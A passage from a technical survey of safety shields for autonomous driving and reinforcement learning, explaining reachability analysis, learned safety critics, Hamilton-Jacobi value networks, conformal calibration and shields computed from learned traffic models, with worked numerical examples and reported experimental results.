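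The saved manoeuvre also protects the car if the computer is too slow. Kochdumper and colleagues propose setting aside a fixed time for the calculation and starting the check from the states the car could reach by the end of that time. If the computer misses this deadline, the car can continue with the last safe plan.

The shield can work with almost any driving program because it checks only the actions the program proposes. *SanDRA* (2025) applies this approach to a large language model that chooses driving manoeuvres. It checks the model's suggestions in order until reachability analysis confirms that one is safe. In parallel, it computes a way to reach a state in which the car can remain safe indefinitely.

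Hard braking could leave the car stopped in another vehicle's lane, as in the earlier left-turn example, so the check has to cover where the car stops as well as the braking.

### Faster checks with weaker guarantees

*Integrated Decision and Control* (Guan, Ren and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler check for a car at a busy intersection. Its shield also chooses the safe action nearest to the one the policy proposes, but it predicts a single path for each surrounding vehicle instead of every possible one. It calculates that path by keeping the vehicle's current speed constant and using a fixed turning rate for its route. An action passes if the next five predicted states, which cover half a second, are free of collisions.

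Over half a second, this prediction is fairly accurate. If another driver accelerates at 3 m/s², the predicted position is wrong by about 0.4 m. The shield represents each vehicle by two circles of 2.5 m radius, which leaves some room for this error. But a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 2.5 seconds to stop, and by then the same prediction could be wrong by 9.4 m. The shield can therefore approve an action that makes a collision unavoidable after the half-second horizon, but extending the horizon would make it depend on predictions that are often wrong.

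In 100 simulated runs, Guan and colleagues' system had no collisions, while a policy from ordinary reinforcement learning had 31. But the two policies were trained differently, so we cannot tell how much the shield contributed. A rule-based driver also had no collisions but took an average of 24.4 seconds to cross, compared with 7.9 seconds for the shielded car. The system needed less than 10 milliseconds per decision. Guan and colleagues also tested it in a real car at a real intersection, but the surrounding traffic was simulated.

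Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020), in *ShieldNN*, prove their shield safe in advance, but for a much narrower problem. The car must avoid a single stationary obstacle, and the shield can change only the steering. It relies on a *barrier function*, a formula that gives a number for each state. As long as the car's actions keep this number from falling below zero, the car stays safe. The formula requires the car to keep a distance of at least

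r̄ / (σ cos(ξ/2) + 1 − σ)

from the centre of the obstacle. Here r̄ is the smallest distance allowed in any direction, σ is a setting between 0 and 1, and ξ is the angle between the car's heading and the direction pointing away from the obstacle. In the experiments, r̄ was 4 m and σ was 0.48. A car driving directly away could therefore be 4 m from the obstacle, but one pointing straight at it had to be at least 7.7 m away.

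Ferlez and colleagues then built a small neural network to correct any steering angle that would violate this condition. They constructed it from straight-line segments chosen to stay within the proven limits, instead of fitting it to driving data. The proof therefore covers the network itself, which is rarely possible for a learned shield.

They tested the network in the Carla simulator with standing pedestrians as obstacles, running each policy 200 times with and without the shield:

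| How the policy was trained | Runs that hit a pedestrian, shield off | Shield on |
|---|---|---|
| Without obstacles | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| With obstacles, without the shield | 8.5% | 0% |
| With obstacles and the shield | 44% | 0% |

The last row confirms that a policy trained with a shield still needs it after training. With the shield off, that policy hit pedestrians about five times as often as the policy that had learned to avoid them itself.

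The proof applies to a simplified vehicle, and Ferlez and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.5% to the difference between that vehicle and the simulated one. This difference can be large. If the car points straight at an obstacle, the shield's condition requires a turn with a radius of about 4.9 m. At 40 km/h, the target speed in the test, this means a sideways acceleration of about 25 m/s², or two and a half times gravity. The simplified vehicle can make this turn because the model puts no limit on tyre grip, but an ordinary car would skid.

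The shield also does not account for the edges of the road. At the end of training, the shielded policy hit the kerb in 30% of runs, compared with 8% for the policy trained with obstacles but no shield. Ferlez and colleagues explain that the shield steers the car away from pedestrians and so towards the kerb. On a real street, this could endanger other pedestrians on the pavement.

### The price of wide sets

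Full reachability analysis avoids these gaps but blocks many safe actions, partly because of how the calculation is done. Kochdumper and colleagues list several causes, including the enlarged obstacles and the limited range of manoeuvres considered, and note that more computation can reduce them all. More computation cannot reduce the uncertainty about what other drivers will do. If another vehicle can accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s², the stretch of road where it could be grows from 1.9 m after 0.8 seconds to 48 m after 4 seconds.

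Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, measured the cost of this growth. Their system is a complete planner and not an add-on shield, but it uses the same kind of sets. It starts by assuming that other drivers change speed by at most 0.2 m/s², which gives a stretch of only 3.2 m after 4 seconds, and it widens the set whenever a driver does something outside it. They compared three versions of the planner in a motorway scenario where another car changes lane, pauses, and then suddenly cuts in:

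| Assumption about other drivers | Collision rate | Closest distance | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One predicted path | 27% | 0.31 m | 234 m |
| Anything up to 3 m/s² | 0% | 6.53 m | 186 m |
| Limits learned while driving | 0% | 1.48 m | 228 m |

The worst-case version travelled 20% less far than the version with a single prediction, while the version with learned limits travelled about 2% less far. These figures come from only 33 runs of each version, all in one scenario. Poor sensors also widen the sets. When Yang and colleagues increased the variance of the measurement noise tenfold, the planner with learned limits still had no collisions, but its average distance fell to 188 m.

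Narrower sets also weaken the guarantee. The proof for continuous driving assumes that the learned limits stay valid for longer than the 4-second planning horizon. A driver who brakes harder than ever before breaks this assumption just when the car most needs it to hold. The planner then widens the set, but a safe manoeuvre may no longer exist. The absence of collisions in the cut-in test is encouraging, but the proof does not guarantee it.

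The worst-case sets from SPOT, as Kochdumper and colleagues used it, and those in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* include only movements that respect traffic rules, so the guarantee does not cover a driver who runs a red light. Without this restriction, the sets would include an oncoming car swerving across the centre line at any moment, and the shield would hardly ever let its own car pass oncoming traffic.

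### Recent work on speed and reactions

In *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use intervals to over-approximate reachable sets. This is fast enough to do while driving, so the sets don't need to be stored in advance. They report performance similar to that of a leading planner that needs heavy computation beforehand. Their method reduced safety violations by more than 99% in a racing simulation, and a model racing car using it drove without crashing.

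Other methods are designed to reduce caution by accounting for the car's ability to react. A check based on reachable sets usually requires one plan that is safe whatever other road users do. If an approaching car might go left or right, the plan has to avoid both paths, even though the shielded car could wait to see which one the driver takes. The game-based grid shields described earlier do not have this problem because they let the car choose again after each move.

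In *DualShield*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) bring this advantage to continuous actions. For each relative position and motion of two vehicles, they compute in advance the smallest distance between them if the shielded car responds as well as possible and the other driver behaves as dangerously as possible. While the car is driving, the shield makes the smallest change to the steering and acceleration that keeps this value from falling below zero. They tested the method in simulated U-turns across traffic.

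The preparation still needs a grid, because the standard way to compute these distances divides the states into cells. DualShield keeps the grid manageable by considering one other vehicle at a time and reusing the result for each. As with the separate tables for the left turn, the safe responses to two vehicles can conflict. When they do, DualShield relaxes the safety condition at a high penalty so the car always has an action to carry out, though that action is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

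## Learning a shield as a neural network

A neural network can serve as a shield and run within milliseconds, without a stored table or a new reachability calculation at every step. Some of these networks estimate the probability of failure, while others estimate how much clearance the car can still keep from an obstacle. Ordinary training does not limit how large the error in either estimate can be.

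### Training a safety critic

A *safety critic* estimates the failure probability of each action in each state. It learns from recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and a note of whether that next state was forbidden. It doesn't need to know the traffic probabilities, because the recorded steps reflect them. For each step, the training program computes a *target* for the critic's estimate:

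- If the next state is forbidden, the target is 1.
- Otherwise, the target is the critic's current estimate for the safest action in the next state.

The program then moves the estimate part of the way towards the target:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (target − old estimate)

Here α is a small number, such as 0.1. This is value iteration with recorded steps in place of known probabilities.

On the icy road described earlier, braking from 8 m/s at a gap of 10 m has a failure probability of 0.19. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.15 and its estimates for later states are correct. If the car slides, a crash is certain, so the target is 1 and the estimate rises to 0.235. If the brakes work, the safest next action fails with probability 0.1, so the target is 0.1 and the estimate falls to 0.145. The car slides one time in ten, so the targets average 0.19 and the estimate drifts towards the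 correct value.

This update changes weights that also affect the network's estimates for other states, whereas in a table it would change only one entry. The critic can therefore produce estimates for states it was not trained on, but updates from thousands of uneventful steps on an open road can also erase a correct estimate that a junction is dangerous.

The target assumes that the car drives as safely as possible from the next state onwards. Goodall and Belardinelli contrast this with an earlier method, Recovery RL, whose critic learns the risk under the mixture of driving and recovery policies that the car actually follows. They argue that such a critic intervenes too often, because it can reject actions that would be harmless if the car drove more safely afterwards.

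Discounting, which is standard in reinforcement learning, makes distant collisions look less likely than they are. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a 1.2% chance of a crash 20 steps ahead counts as 0.98% and passes a risk limit of 1%. Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this by keeping two sets of estimates. The shield uses the first set to choose the backup action. These estimates apply no discount before a violation, then add a discounted penalty of 1 for every step after it. With a discount of 0.99, the penalties add up to 100, so a failure probability of 1% gives an estimate of 1. The estimates rank the actions correctly, but the shield can't compare them directly with a risk limit.

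The second set estimates the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps, assuming the backup policy takes over after the proposed action. The shield permits the action if this estimate is within the step's share of the total limit. The number of steps must be large enough to detect every unsafe action. Goodall and Belardinelli consider this requirement realistic for a car, because one that can no longer stop in time will hit the obstacle within a limited number of steps.

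### Learning the clearance instead

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* measures the safety of a state by its value, which is the smallest distance in metres that the car will ever have from an obstacle if it drives as well as possible and any opponents behave as dangerously as possible. If the value is zero or negative, a collision is unavoidable. DualShield computes this value for pairs of vehicles.

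For the stationary lorry, the value is the spare distance from earlier, V = g − v²/8, where g is the gap and v is the speed.

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, give the equation that this value has to satisfy:

min{∂V/∂t + H, l − V} = 0

Here *l* is the present clearance and H is the fastest rate at which any available action can raise V. The term ∂V/∂t is zero if the time span is unlimited. Under the equation, either the car is at its closest to the obstacle now, so V equals *l*, or the closest moment is still to come and the best action keeps V constant.

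The formula for the lorry passes this test. If the car accelerates at *a*, its value changes at a rate of −v − (v/4)*a*. Full braking (*a* = −4) makes this rate zero, and every other action makes it negative, so H = 0. The other term, *l* − V, equals v²/8, which is never negative, so the smaller of the two terms is zero, as the equation requires.

Solvers usually find V on a grid, which Lin and Bansal consider impractical beyond about five dimensions. In *DeepReach*, Bansal and Tomlin (2020) instead train a neural network on the equation itself. At sampled states, the program calculates the *residual*, which is how far the left side of the equation is from zero, and adjusts the network to reduce it. This requires the equations of motion but no recorded driving and no collisions. The amount of computation depends on how complicated the set of unsafe states is, not directly on the number of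 dimensions. Bansal and Tomlin tested the method on a nine-dimensional problem with several vehicles and a ten-dimensional one with a narrow passage.

Suppose the network learns g − v²/10 for the lorry, as if the car had better brakes. Under full braking, this learned value falls at 0.2v, so the residual at 10 m/s is −2 m/s. The car takes 2.5 seconds to stop, and over that time the residuals add up to −2.5 m. The network overstates the clearance at 10 m/s by the same 2.5 m.

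A network can also learn by copying a grid solver. *Learning Maximal Safe Sets Using Hypernetworks for MPC-based Local Trajectory Planning* (Derajić, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2025) does this for a delivery robot that receives a map of the distances to nearby obstacles. A large network takes the map as input and outputs the 3,601 weights of a small network, which then gives the value for any position and heading on that map. The grid solver takes about 1 second for each new map, and the large network takes about 2 milliseconds.

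A small error changes whether a state is classified as safe only where the value V is close to zero, so Derajić and colleagues multiply each squared error during training by 1 + 1000 × exp(−10V²). This weight is 1,001 at the boundary (V = 0), about 83 at 0.5 m from it and about 1 at 1 m.

They then tested a planner on a real robot travelling at 0.5 m/s among stationary obstacles in ten different arrangements. One version only had to keep clear of obstacles within its planning horizon. The other also had to end each plan in a state that the network considered safe. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal:

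| Planning horizon | Obstacle distance only | With the learned safe set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0% | 80% |
| 1 s | 0% | 90% |
| 2 s | 30% | 90% |
| 3 s | 70% | 90% |

The network largely made up for a short horizon. The robot still hit something or got stuck in one or two of the ten arrangements. Since Derajić and colleagues did not test the planner with the grid solver's own values, the results don't show whether the network's errors caused these failures. They acknowledge that their method has no safety guarantee.

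### From approximation error to crashes

Suppose a critic's estimate is always within ε of the true failure probability, for every state and action. If the shield compares the estimate with a risk limit L, it can permit actions with a true failure probability of up to L + ε. Lowering the limit to L − ε rules out these wrongly allowed actions, because the true failure probability of a permitted action is then at most (L − ε) + ε = L.

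In exchange, the shield may wrongly block actions whose true failure probability is between L − 2ε and L. If the limit is 0.01 and the error is at most 0.002, the shield uses a limit of 0.008 and may block actions with a true failure probability above 0.006. Goodall and Belardinelli use the same argument to prove the safety of a version of their shield that estimates the transition probabilities from data.

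The critic's error has to be much smaller than the shield's limit. The left-turn shield from earlier had a limit of 0.0001, so a critic whose estimates are always within 0.01 of the truth could still be off by 100 times the limit.

A small average error gives no such protection. A critic with an average error of 0.001 over a million test states could be wrong by 0.001 in every state, or it could be exactly right in 999,000 states and give a failure probability of 0 in the remaining 1,000, where a crash is certain. A margin of 0.001 is enough to make the first critic safe, but not the second. States near the boundary between safe and unsafe are rare, so errors there hardly affect the average.

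Even rare misses add up over a run, as the risks at the 100 driveways did. Suppose a run contains 100 critical decisions, and at each one the shield has a 0.1% chance of permitting an action that leads to a crash. If these misses are independent, the probability of a run without one is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so about 9.5% of runs are unsafe trajectories. Reducing this to 0.01% would require a miss rate of about one in a million per decision.

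The share of unsafe runs depends on how the misses are distributed. If one run in 1,000 goes through an unfamiliar junction and the critic is wrong at every decision in that run, the average miss rate is still 0.1%, but only 0.1% of runs are unsafe. If the same number of misses is spread so that no run contains more than one, 10% are unsafe. The average error per decision is therefore a poor guide to the unsafe-trajectory rate, even when it is the right kind of error to measure.

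### Exact and learned shields on the same task

Goodall and Belardinelli tested several versions of their shield on Mini Pacman, a game with one ghost and 8,124 possible states. They required the player to avoid the ghost in at least 99% of runs. The player earned a reward of 1 for collecting the food. These are averages over ten training runs:

| Shield | Runs without a violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
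| Exact, with known probabilities | 99.7% | 0.995 |
| Using probabilities estimated from data | 98.4% | 0.063 |
| Using a learned critic | 89.4% | 0.912 |
| None | 39.6% | 0.989 |

The player was much safer with the learned critic than with no shield, but 10.6% of its runs still ended in a violation, compared with 0.3% with the exact shield. A run lasts at most 100 steps, so a miss rate of just over 0.1% per step would be enough to produce this result. The shield with estimated probabilities came close to the required safety, but its player hardly ever collected the food.

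The critic in this experiment was a table, so neural-network approximation did not cause the gap. Goodall and Belardinelli say that shortfalls occurred mainly in larger state spaces, where estimation and exploration are harder. The learned critic met its safety requirement in two tasks with only 20 and 400 states. They prove that the critic eventually stops making mistakes if training repeats every action in every state infinitely often, but the proof does not establish how safe the critic is after a finite amount of training.

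The learned critic's advantage is speed. In Mini Pacman, the program ran at about 2,600 steps per second with the critic, compared with about 250 when it calculated the risk from estimated probabilities at every step.

### Why a critic underestimates danger

Collisions are rare in the data. An action with a failure probability of 0.0001 causes one failure in 10,000 attempts on average, but there is a 37% chance that 10,000 attempts contain no failures, in which case the action looks perfectly safe. A working shield makes collisions even rarer, which leaves the critic fewer examples to learn from. A network trained on the Hamilton–Jacobi equation avoids this problem because it learns from the equations of motion.

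The car may also meet states that its training policy never visited. If the policy always keeps a two-second gap to the vehicle ahead, the critic has no training data on half-second gaps. When another driver cuts in and leaves such a gap, the critic has to extrapolate, just when accuracy matters most. *ProSh* reduces this problem by handing control to the backup policy partway through some training runs, so that the critic learns the outcomes of the safest driving from states the main policy reaches.

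Goodall and Belardinelli learn more from each recorded step by also using it to update the estimates for other stages of a traffic-style rule. For the stop-sign rule, the same braking manoeuvre could update the estimates both for a car that has already stopped and for one that has not. In a grid world with a 22-stage rule, learning was slower without these extra updates, and the probability of safety was low.

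Training a network on randomly chosen states covers a region more evenly, but the region is still bounded. In a rocket-landing problem, Lin and Bansal found a group of states whose trajectories left the region where they had trained the network. They note that grid solvers have the same difficulty at the edge of the grid.

Choosing the action that looks safest makes a critic too optimistic even if its errors average to zero. Suppose four actions each have a true failure probability of 0.02, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.01 too low or 0.01 too high. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the four estimates is 0.01 in 15 cases out of 16, and its average is about 0.011, little more than half the true value. Because the training target uses this lowest estimate, the error spreads to earlier states.

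The driving policy adds a second selection effect because it is trained to favor actions that earn a high reward, and risky actions often do. If the critic wrongly permits even one such action, the policy may learn to propose it repeatedly. Goodall and Belardinelli warn that a policy can get stuck this way early in training. To address this, they give rejected actions a value of zero when updating the driving policy, so that it stops preferring risky actions once the critic learns to reject them.

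A common training method, TD3, can make the bias worse. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates as the target, which is cautious when they estimate reward but optimistic when they estimate risk. *ProSh* uses a weighted mixture of the lower estimate and the average. If the estimates are 0.01 and 0.03 and the weights are equal, the target is 0.015 instead of TD3's 0.01. This reduces the underestimation, but using the higher estimate, 0.03, would be more cautious.

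### A guarantee that depends on the largest error

*ProSh* combines a learned critic with the kind of risk budget described earlier. The critic estimates the lowest future cost the car can achieve after each action. If the policy's proposals would exceed the budget, the shield mixes them with the backup action at random.

Suppose the remaining budget is 0.05, and the expected future cost is 0.08 for the action the policy proposes and 0.02 for the backup action. If we ignore the discount, the shield would carry out each action with probability one half, which meets the budget with an average cost of 0.05. But a car using this rule would take the riskier action on half of its runs.

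The paper proves the following bound for any policy under this shield, provided the starting budget is at least as large as the critic's estimate of the lowest achievable cost:

expected discounted cost ≤ starting budget + 2Δ/(1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount and Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action. If γ is 0.99 and Δ is 0.001, the second term is 0.2. If a collision has a cost of 1, a budget of 0.01 then guarantees only that the expected cost is at most 0.21. To keep the second term below 0.01, Δ would have to be below 0.00005.

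The bound is useful because it holds during training as well as afterwards and doesn't require a known traffic model. But it requires a limit on the largest error, which ordinary testing can't establish. The paper lists conditions under which this error shrinks to zero, such as exact Q-learning in a finite state space with enough exploration. An engineer can't use these conditions to determine how large the error is in a particular network when the car is deployed.

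The experiments covered six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs for each method. In the two tasks with a speed limit, *ProSh* kept the cost below its limit throughout training. In the two tasks where a robot had to drive in circles, it kept the cost below the limit after a few steps. It was less reliable in the two tasks where a robot had to reach a goal among hazards. The average cost stayed below the limit in both, but the paper classes the method as unsafe in one, and in the other the cost exceeded the limit once the variation between training runs was included. The limits applied to expected cost (5 or 10), not to the probability of a collision, so these results provide little evidence about rare crashes.

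### Margins and ensembles

The simplest way to correct for errors in a Hamilton–Jacobi network is to require a learned clearance greater than some margin δ instead of greater than zero. Lin and Bansal set δ to the highest clearance that the network assigns to any state from which the car would actually crash under the network's own safety controller. Every state with a learned clearance above δ is therefore safe under that controller.

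For the network that learned g − v²/10, suppose the car's speed is at most 10 m/s and its controller brakes fully whenever necessary. The worst error is at 10 m/s, where a car that can only just stop has a true value of 0 and a learned value of 2.5 m, so the margin is 2.5 m. The same margin applies in every state, so a large error in one state can make it too large in all the others. At 4 m/s, for example, the network's error is only 0.4 m, so the shield requires 2.1 m more than necessary.

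Finding the exact margin would require checking every state. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022), the earlier paper by Lin and Bansal that introduced this correction, also offers a practical alternative that uses random samples and gives a probabilistic guarantee. It leaves a correction that varies between states to future work.

Another repair is to train several critics and use the highest of their risk estimates. If each of five critics has a 10% chance of missing a danger, independently of the others, the chance that all five miss it is only 0.001%. But if they learned from the same data, and those data contain no cyclists coming from the left, all five may miss one. Disagreement between critics can be a useful warning, but agreement doesn't guarantee anything unless their errors are independent.

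### Calibrating the safe set

*Conformal prediction* uses data held back from training to measure how large a margin needs to be. Suppose an engineer measures the critic's error in 9,999 held-out states and uses the largest error as the margin. The error in one more state from the same source then has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the margin. This bound holds for any network and any distribution of errors.

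A safety critic's error is hard to measure, because estimating the true failure probability in even one state can take thousands of simulated runs. Measuring the error is easier in a Hamilton–Jacobi problem without random disturbances, because a single run from each state shows whether the safety controller avoids a collision.

Lin and Bansal use this fact to test the whole set of states that a network considers safe. They draw N independent states from the set, simulate the safety controller from each one, and count the number of failures, k. They then choose ε so that

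Σ C(N, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k. The left side is the probability of seeing no more than k failures if a fraction ε of the set were unsafe. With confidence 1 − β, the unsafe fraction is therefore at most ε. If there are no failures, the left side is simply (1 − ε)ᴺ. To show with 95% confidence that at most 0.01% of the set is unsafe, the engineer then needs about 30,000 samples. Lin and Bansal derive the same result from conformal prediction and from a second statistical method, scenario optimisation, and show that the two are equivalent here.

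One test of the method involved three vehicles that move at constant speed and can only steer. Of 3,684,118 sampled states, 731 were failures, or about 0.02%. This shows with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the set from which the states were sampled is safe.

Their earlier method, which could certify a set only if the sample contained no failures, certified a set with a volume of 0.56 as 99.999% safe. By tolerating some failures, the new method could certify a set with a volume of 0.81, but only as 99.974% safe. The set is about 45% larger, but the upper bound on its unsafe share is 26 times as high.

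For a shield, the most important assumption is that states occur as often in driving as in the test. Suppose 0.026% of the certified set is unsafe, and all the unsafe states lie in a border region that makes up 1% of the set. Then 2.6% of the border region is unsafe. If a policy that favors speed makes 10% of its decisions there, 0.26% of its decisions are in unsafe states. If each such decision leads to a crash and the decisions are independent, about 23% of runs with 100 decisions are unsafe. An engineer can reduce this problem by sampling the test states from runs of the shielded policy, but must repeat the test if the policy changes.

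The guarantee also assumes that the simulation matches the real vehicles. In the three-vehicle problem, the controller steers all three vehicles so that they avoid one another. Real drivers don't cooperate like this, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

Retraining can make the certified set larger. Lin and Bansal simulate the safety controller from many states, record the smallest clearance in each run, and retrain the network on these clearances. They give underestimates a thousandth of the normal weight, so training concentrates on states where the network overestimates the clearance. With a requirement of 99.99% safety, retraining increased the certified volume for the three vehicles only from 0.782 to 0.80. In a rocket-landing problem with forbidden zones, no set met the requirement with the original network, but retraining produced one with a volume of 0.19.

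### Proving a bound for every state

*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) replaces sampling with a formal proof that the network's residual in the Hamilton–Jacobi equation stays below a fixed bound at every point in the chosen region. From this bound, it derives one set that is certain to contain all the unsafe states and another that contains only unsafe states. A shield would keep the car out of the first set.

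The lorry example shows why a bound on the residual is enough. The network's error was the sum of the residuals while the car braked. If the residual had never exceeded 0.1 m/s in either direction, the error after 2.5 seconds would have been at most 0.25 m, and a margin of that size would have removed every wrongly allowed action. A car at motorway speed takes longer to stop, so the residuals add up for longer and it needs either a smaller residual or a larger margin.

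Unlike a calibrated safe set, a set with this kind of proof remains valid if the driving policy changes or exploits the network's weak points, because the proof doesn't depend on how often the car visits each state. The proof relies on the equations of motion and the limits assumed for other road users, and it covers only the region that was verified.

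## Learning the traffic model and computing the shield from it

An engineer can learn a model of the traffic from recorded data and compute the shield from that model, using the same planning methods as for grid shields. Statistical methods can bound the model's error, at least for traffic like that in the recordings. This approach is a compromise between formal proofs about a network, which require equations of motion and assumed limits on other road users, and safety critics, which require neither but have a largest error that ordinary testing cannot establish.

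### Counting what other drivers do

Suppose a car is about to turn left in front of an oncoming vehicle, and an unknown share of drivers accelerate when they see the turning car. If the driver accelerates, turning at once always ends in a collision. Creeping forward ends in a collision in one in ten such cases, because the car can usually stop in time. Waiting is always safe. The risk limit is 0.01.

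The simplest estimate of the probability that a driver accelerates is the share of recorded drivers who did. But if the true probability is 5%, a recording of 20 drivers contains no accelerating driver 36% of the time. The estimate is then 0, and the shield permits a turn with five times the acceptable risk.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces the single estimate with a Clopper–Pearson interval. For 95% confidence, the upper end is the share at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing so few accelerating drivers, and the lower end is the share at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing so many. The shield plans with whichever value in the interval is worst for the car. If the true share is 0.5%, a growing recording might have this effect:

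| Drivers recorded | Accelerated | 95% interval | Worst-case risk of creeping | Worst-case risk of turning | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0–16.8% | 1.68% | 16.8% | Wait |
| 100 | 0 | 0–3.6% | 0.36% | 3.6% | Wait, creep |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.16–1.16% | 0.12% | 1.16% | Wait, creep |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.37–0.66% | 0.07% | 0.66% | Wait, creep, turn |

A full traffic model has many such probabilities, and the guarantee requires all their intervals to be correct, so the method divides the acceptable chance of error among them. With 1,000 probabilities and 95% confidence overall, each interval may be wrong only 0.005% of the time. If none of 100 observed drivers accelerated, the upper end of the interval is 10.1% instead of 3.6%, which is just high enough for the shield to block creeping forward.

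The method then runs value iteration with the worst probabilities in the intervals and gives the car a risk budget for the whole run. At the chosen confidence level, every policy that obeys the shield stays within the limit under the true probabilities, during and after training. Heck and colleagues note that their shields could also use a learned model if its accuracy comes with a formal guarantee.

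Data alone cannot show that an event is impossible. The engineer must either list the possible next states or assume a minimum probability for any event that can happen. If that minimum is 0.001, enough data can rule out an event that never appeared. A driver who swerves across the centre line once in a million encounters violates the assumption, so the guarantee does not cover that driver.

The experiments used media streaming, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples of each action in each state. The shields with intervals met their safety requirement, but those with single estimates often missed it when the number of samples was small or moderate. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the intervals from small samples were too wide to build any shield. Each measurement used 45 test runs, 15 from each of three training runs. A shield that fails in 1% of runs has a 64%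 chance of showing no failure in 45, so the proof is stronger evidence than the tests.

None of these tasks involved driving, and the data came from a simulator that could start in any state. A traffic simulator of this kind contains its makers' assumptions about drivers. The intervals would limit the shield's error relative to the simulator, but they would not account for differences between the simulator and real traffic.

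### Updating the shield during training

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) collect the data while the policy trains. Their program is given the possible next states but not their probabilities. It counts what happens after each action and recomputes the model and the shield every 1,000 runs. The shield permits actions with a failure probability of at most 0.05 over the next 100 steps. If there are none, it permits the actions whose failure probability is within 0.01 of the lowest.

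One of their methods uses Hoeffding's inequality, which puts the true probability within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the observed share after *n* observations, where δ is the acceptable chance of error. This margin doesn't depend on how rare the event is. For 50 accelerating drivers out of 10,000, the upper end of the interval is 1.86%, so the shield would still block the turn, whereas Clopper–Pearson gives an upper end of 0.66%. Their default method starts with a wide interval and needs less data to narrow it, but it has no guarantee for a finite amount of data.

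Caution can prevent the shield from improving. If the interval for an action's risk is 10–30% and the limit is 20%, a worst-case shield blocks the action and so never collects the data that might show it to be safe. Similarly, a car that always waits at the junction sees how drivers treat a waiting car, but not how they react to one that has started to turn. Brorholt and colleagues therefore make the agent choose at random from all actions, including those the shield blocks, on 5% of its steps. When they restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the agent failed to find better routes in two of five tasks. Without that restriction, a 100-step run contains five unshielded choices on average, which is unacceptable on a public road.

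None of the five tasks involved road traffic. In one, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of runs, compared with 4.5% for a shield computed from the true probabilities and about 4% for the adaptive shield. The result depended heavily on how far ahead the adaptive shield looked:

| Look-ahead | Unsafe runs | Average reward |
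|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 steps | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 50 steps | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 100 steps | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 steps | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In the task closest to driving, an aircraft must keep its vertical distance from another that changes altitude at random. With the adaptive shield, 8.3% of runs were unsafe, although the shield's limit for each action was 5%. A moving opponent takes more data to learn than a fixed hazard, and the shield mostly had to use its rule for states where no action was permitted. More frequent updates, every 250 runs, raised the share of unsafe runs to 12.9%.

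Brorholt and colleagues also found that planning for the worst case did not always produce a safer policy. The route the agent has tried most often has the narrowest intervals, so it looks safer than routes with little data. The shield can then keep the agent on a mediocre route when a less familiar one would be safer.

### Fitting continuous dynamics

Counting requires a finite list of states, but a car's position and speed vary continuously. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian, 2024) instead fits a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that gives each prediction an uncertainty that is small near the data and large far from them. A neural network first transforms the inputs to make the predictions more accurate.

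From this uncertainty they calculate a bound on the model error that holds with a chosen probability. The bound assumes that the random noise has a known maximum, and that the true function is no more irregular than a chosen constant allows. For each cell and action, the program then combines model error, noise and cell error:

1. It predicts where the action leads from every state in the cell.
2. It widens this range by the noise and by the bound on the model error.
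3. It calculates the upper probability of reaching another cell from the noise values for which the widened range touches that cell.
4. It calculates the lower probability from the noise values for which the widened range lies entirely inside that cell.

The upper probabilities also include the small chance that the bound on the model error is wrong. The result is an interval MDP, as in the earlier section on grid error, but its intervals account for model error as well as cell size.

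Suppose a car is 40 to 42 m from the lorry and holds its speed of 10 m/s for one second. An exact model would put it 30 to 32 m away, in a single 2 m cell. Noise of up to 0.2 m and a model error of up to 0.5 m widen the range to 29.3–32.7 m, which overlaps three cells and fits inside none of them, so the probability assigned to each could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Cells of 0.2 m would reduce the range from 3.4 m to 1.6 m, but no grid could bring it below 1.4 m. More data could reduce the part due to model error, but not the part due to noise.

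The program removes actions until even the most dangerous policy that the shield permits has a failure probability below the limit. In states where no action meets the limit, the program keeps the safest action but provides no guarantee. Reed and Lahijanian prove that, for the certified states, the limit also holds in the real system if their assumptions are correct.

They first tested the method on a two-dimensional system, with 1,000 data points for each action and a risk limit of 0.05. In three environments, they simulated 1,000 steps from each of a million random starting states, and the shielded system never broke its safety rule. Computing each shield took about 16 minutes, nearly all of it spent working out where the actions lead.

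Reed and Lahijanian's second test used a satellite simulator with 35 actions, such as pointing at the sun or photographing a target. The model had six variables and 51,450 cells, and took 17 hours to build. All 1,000 satellites that acted at random without the shield failed before completing ten orbits, and all 1,000 with the shield survived. But the shield guaranteed safety for only the next two one-minute steps. When they required safety for all time, the algorithm found no safe action. They suspect their six variables leave out too much about the satellite.

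Neither test involved driving, and both assumptions would hold less well in traffic. A car's response changes abruptly when a tyre loses its grip, and a driver's decision to stop or go has too large an effect to model as a small disturbance around a smooth prediction.

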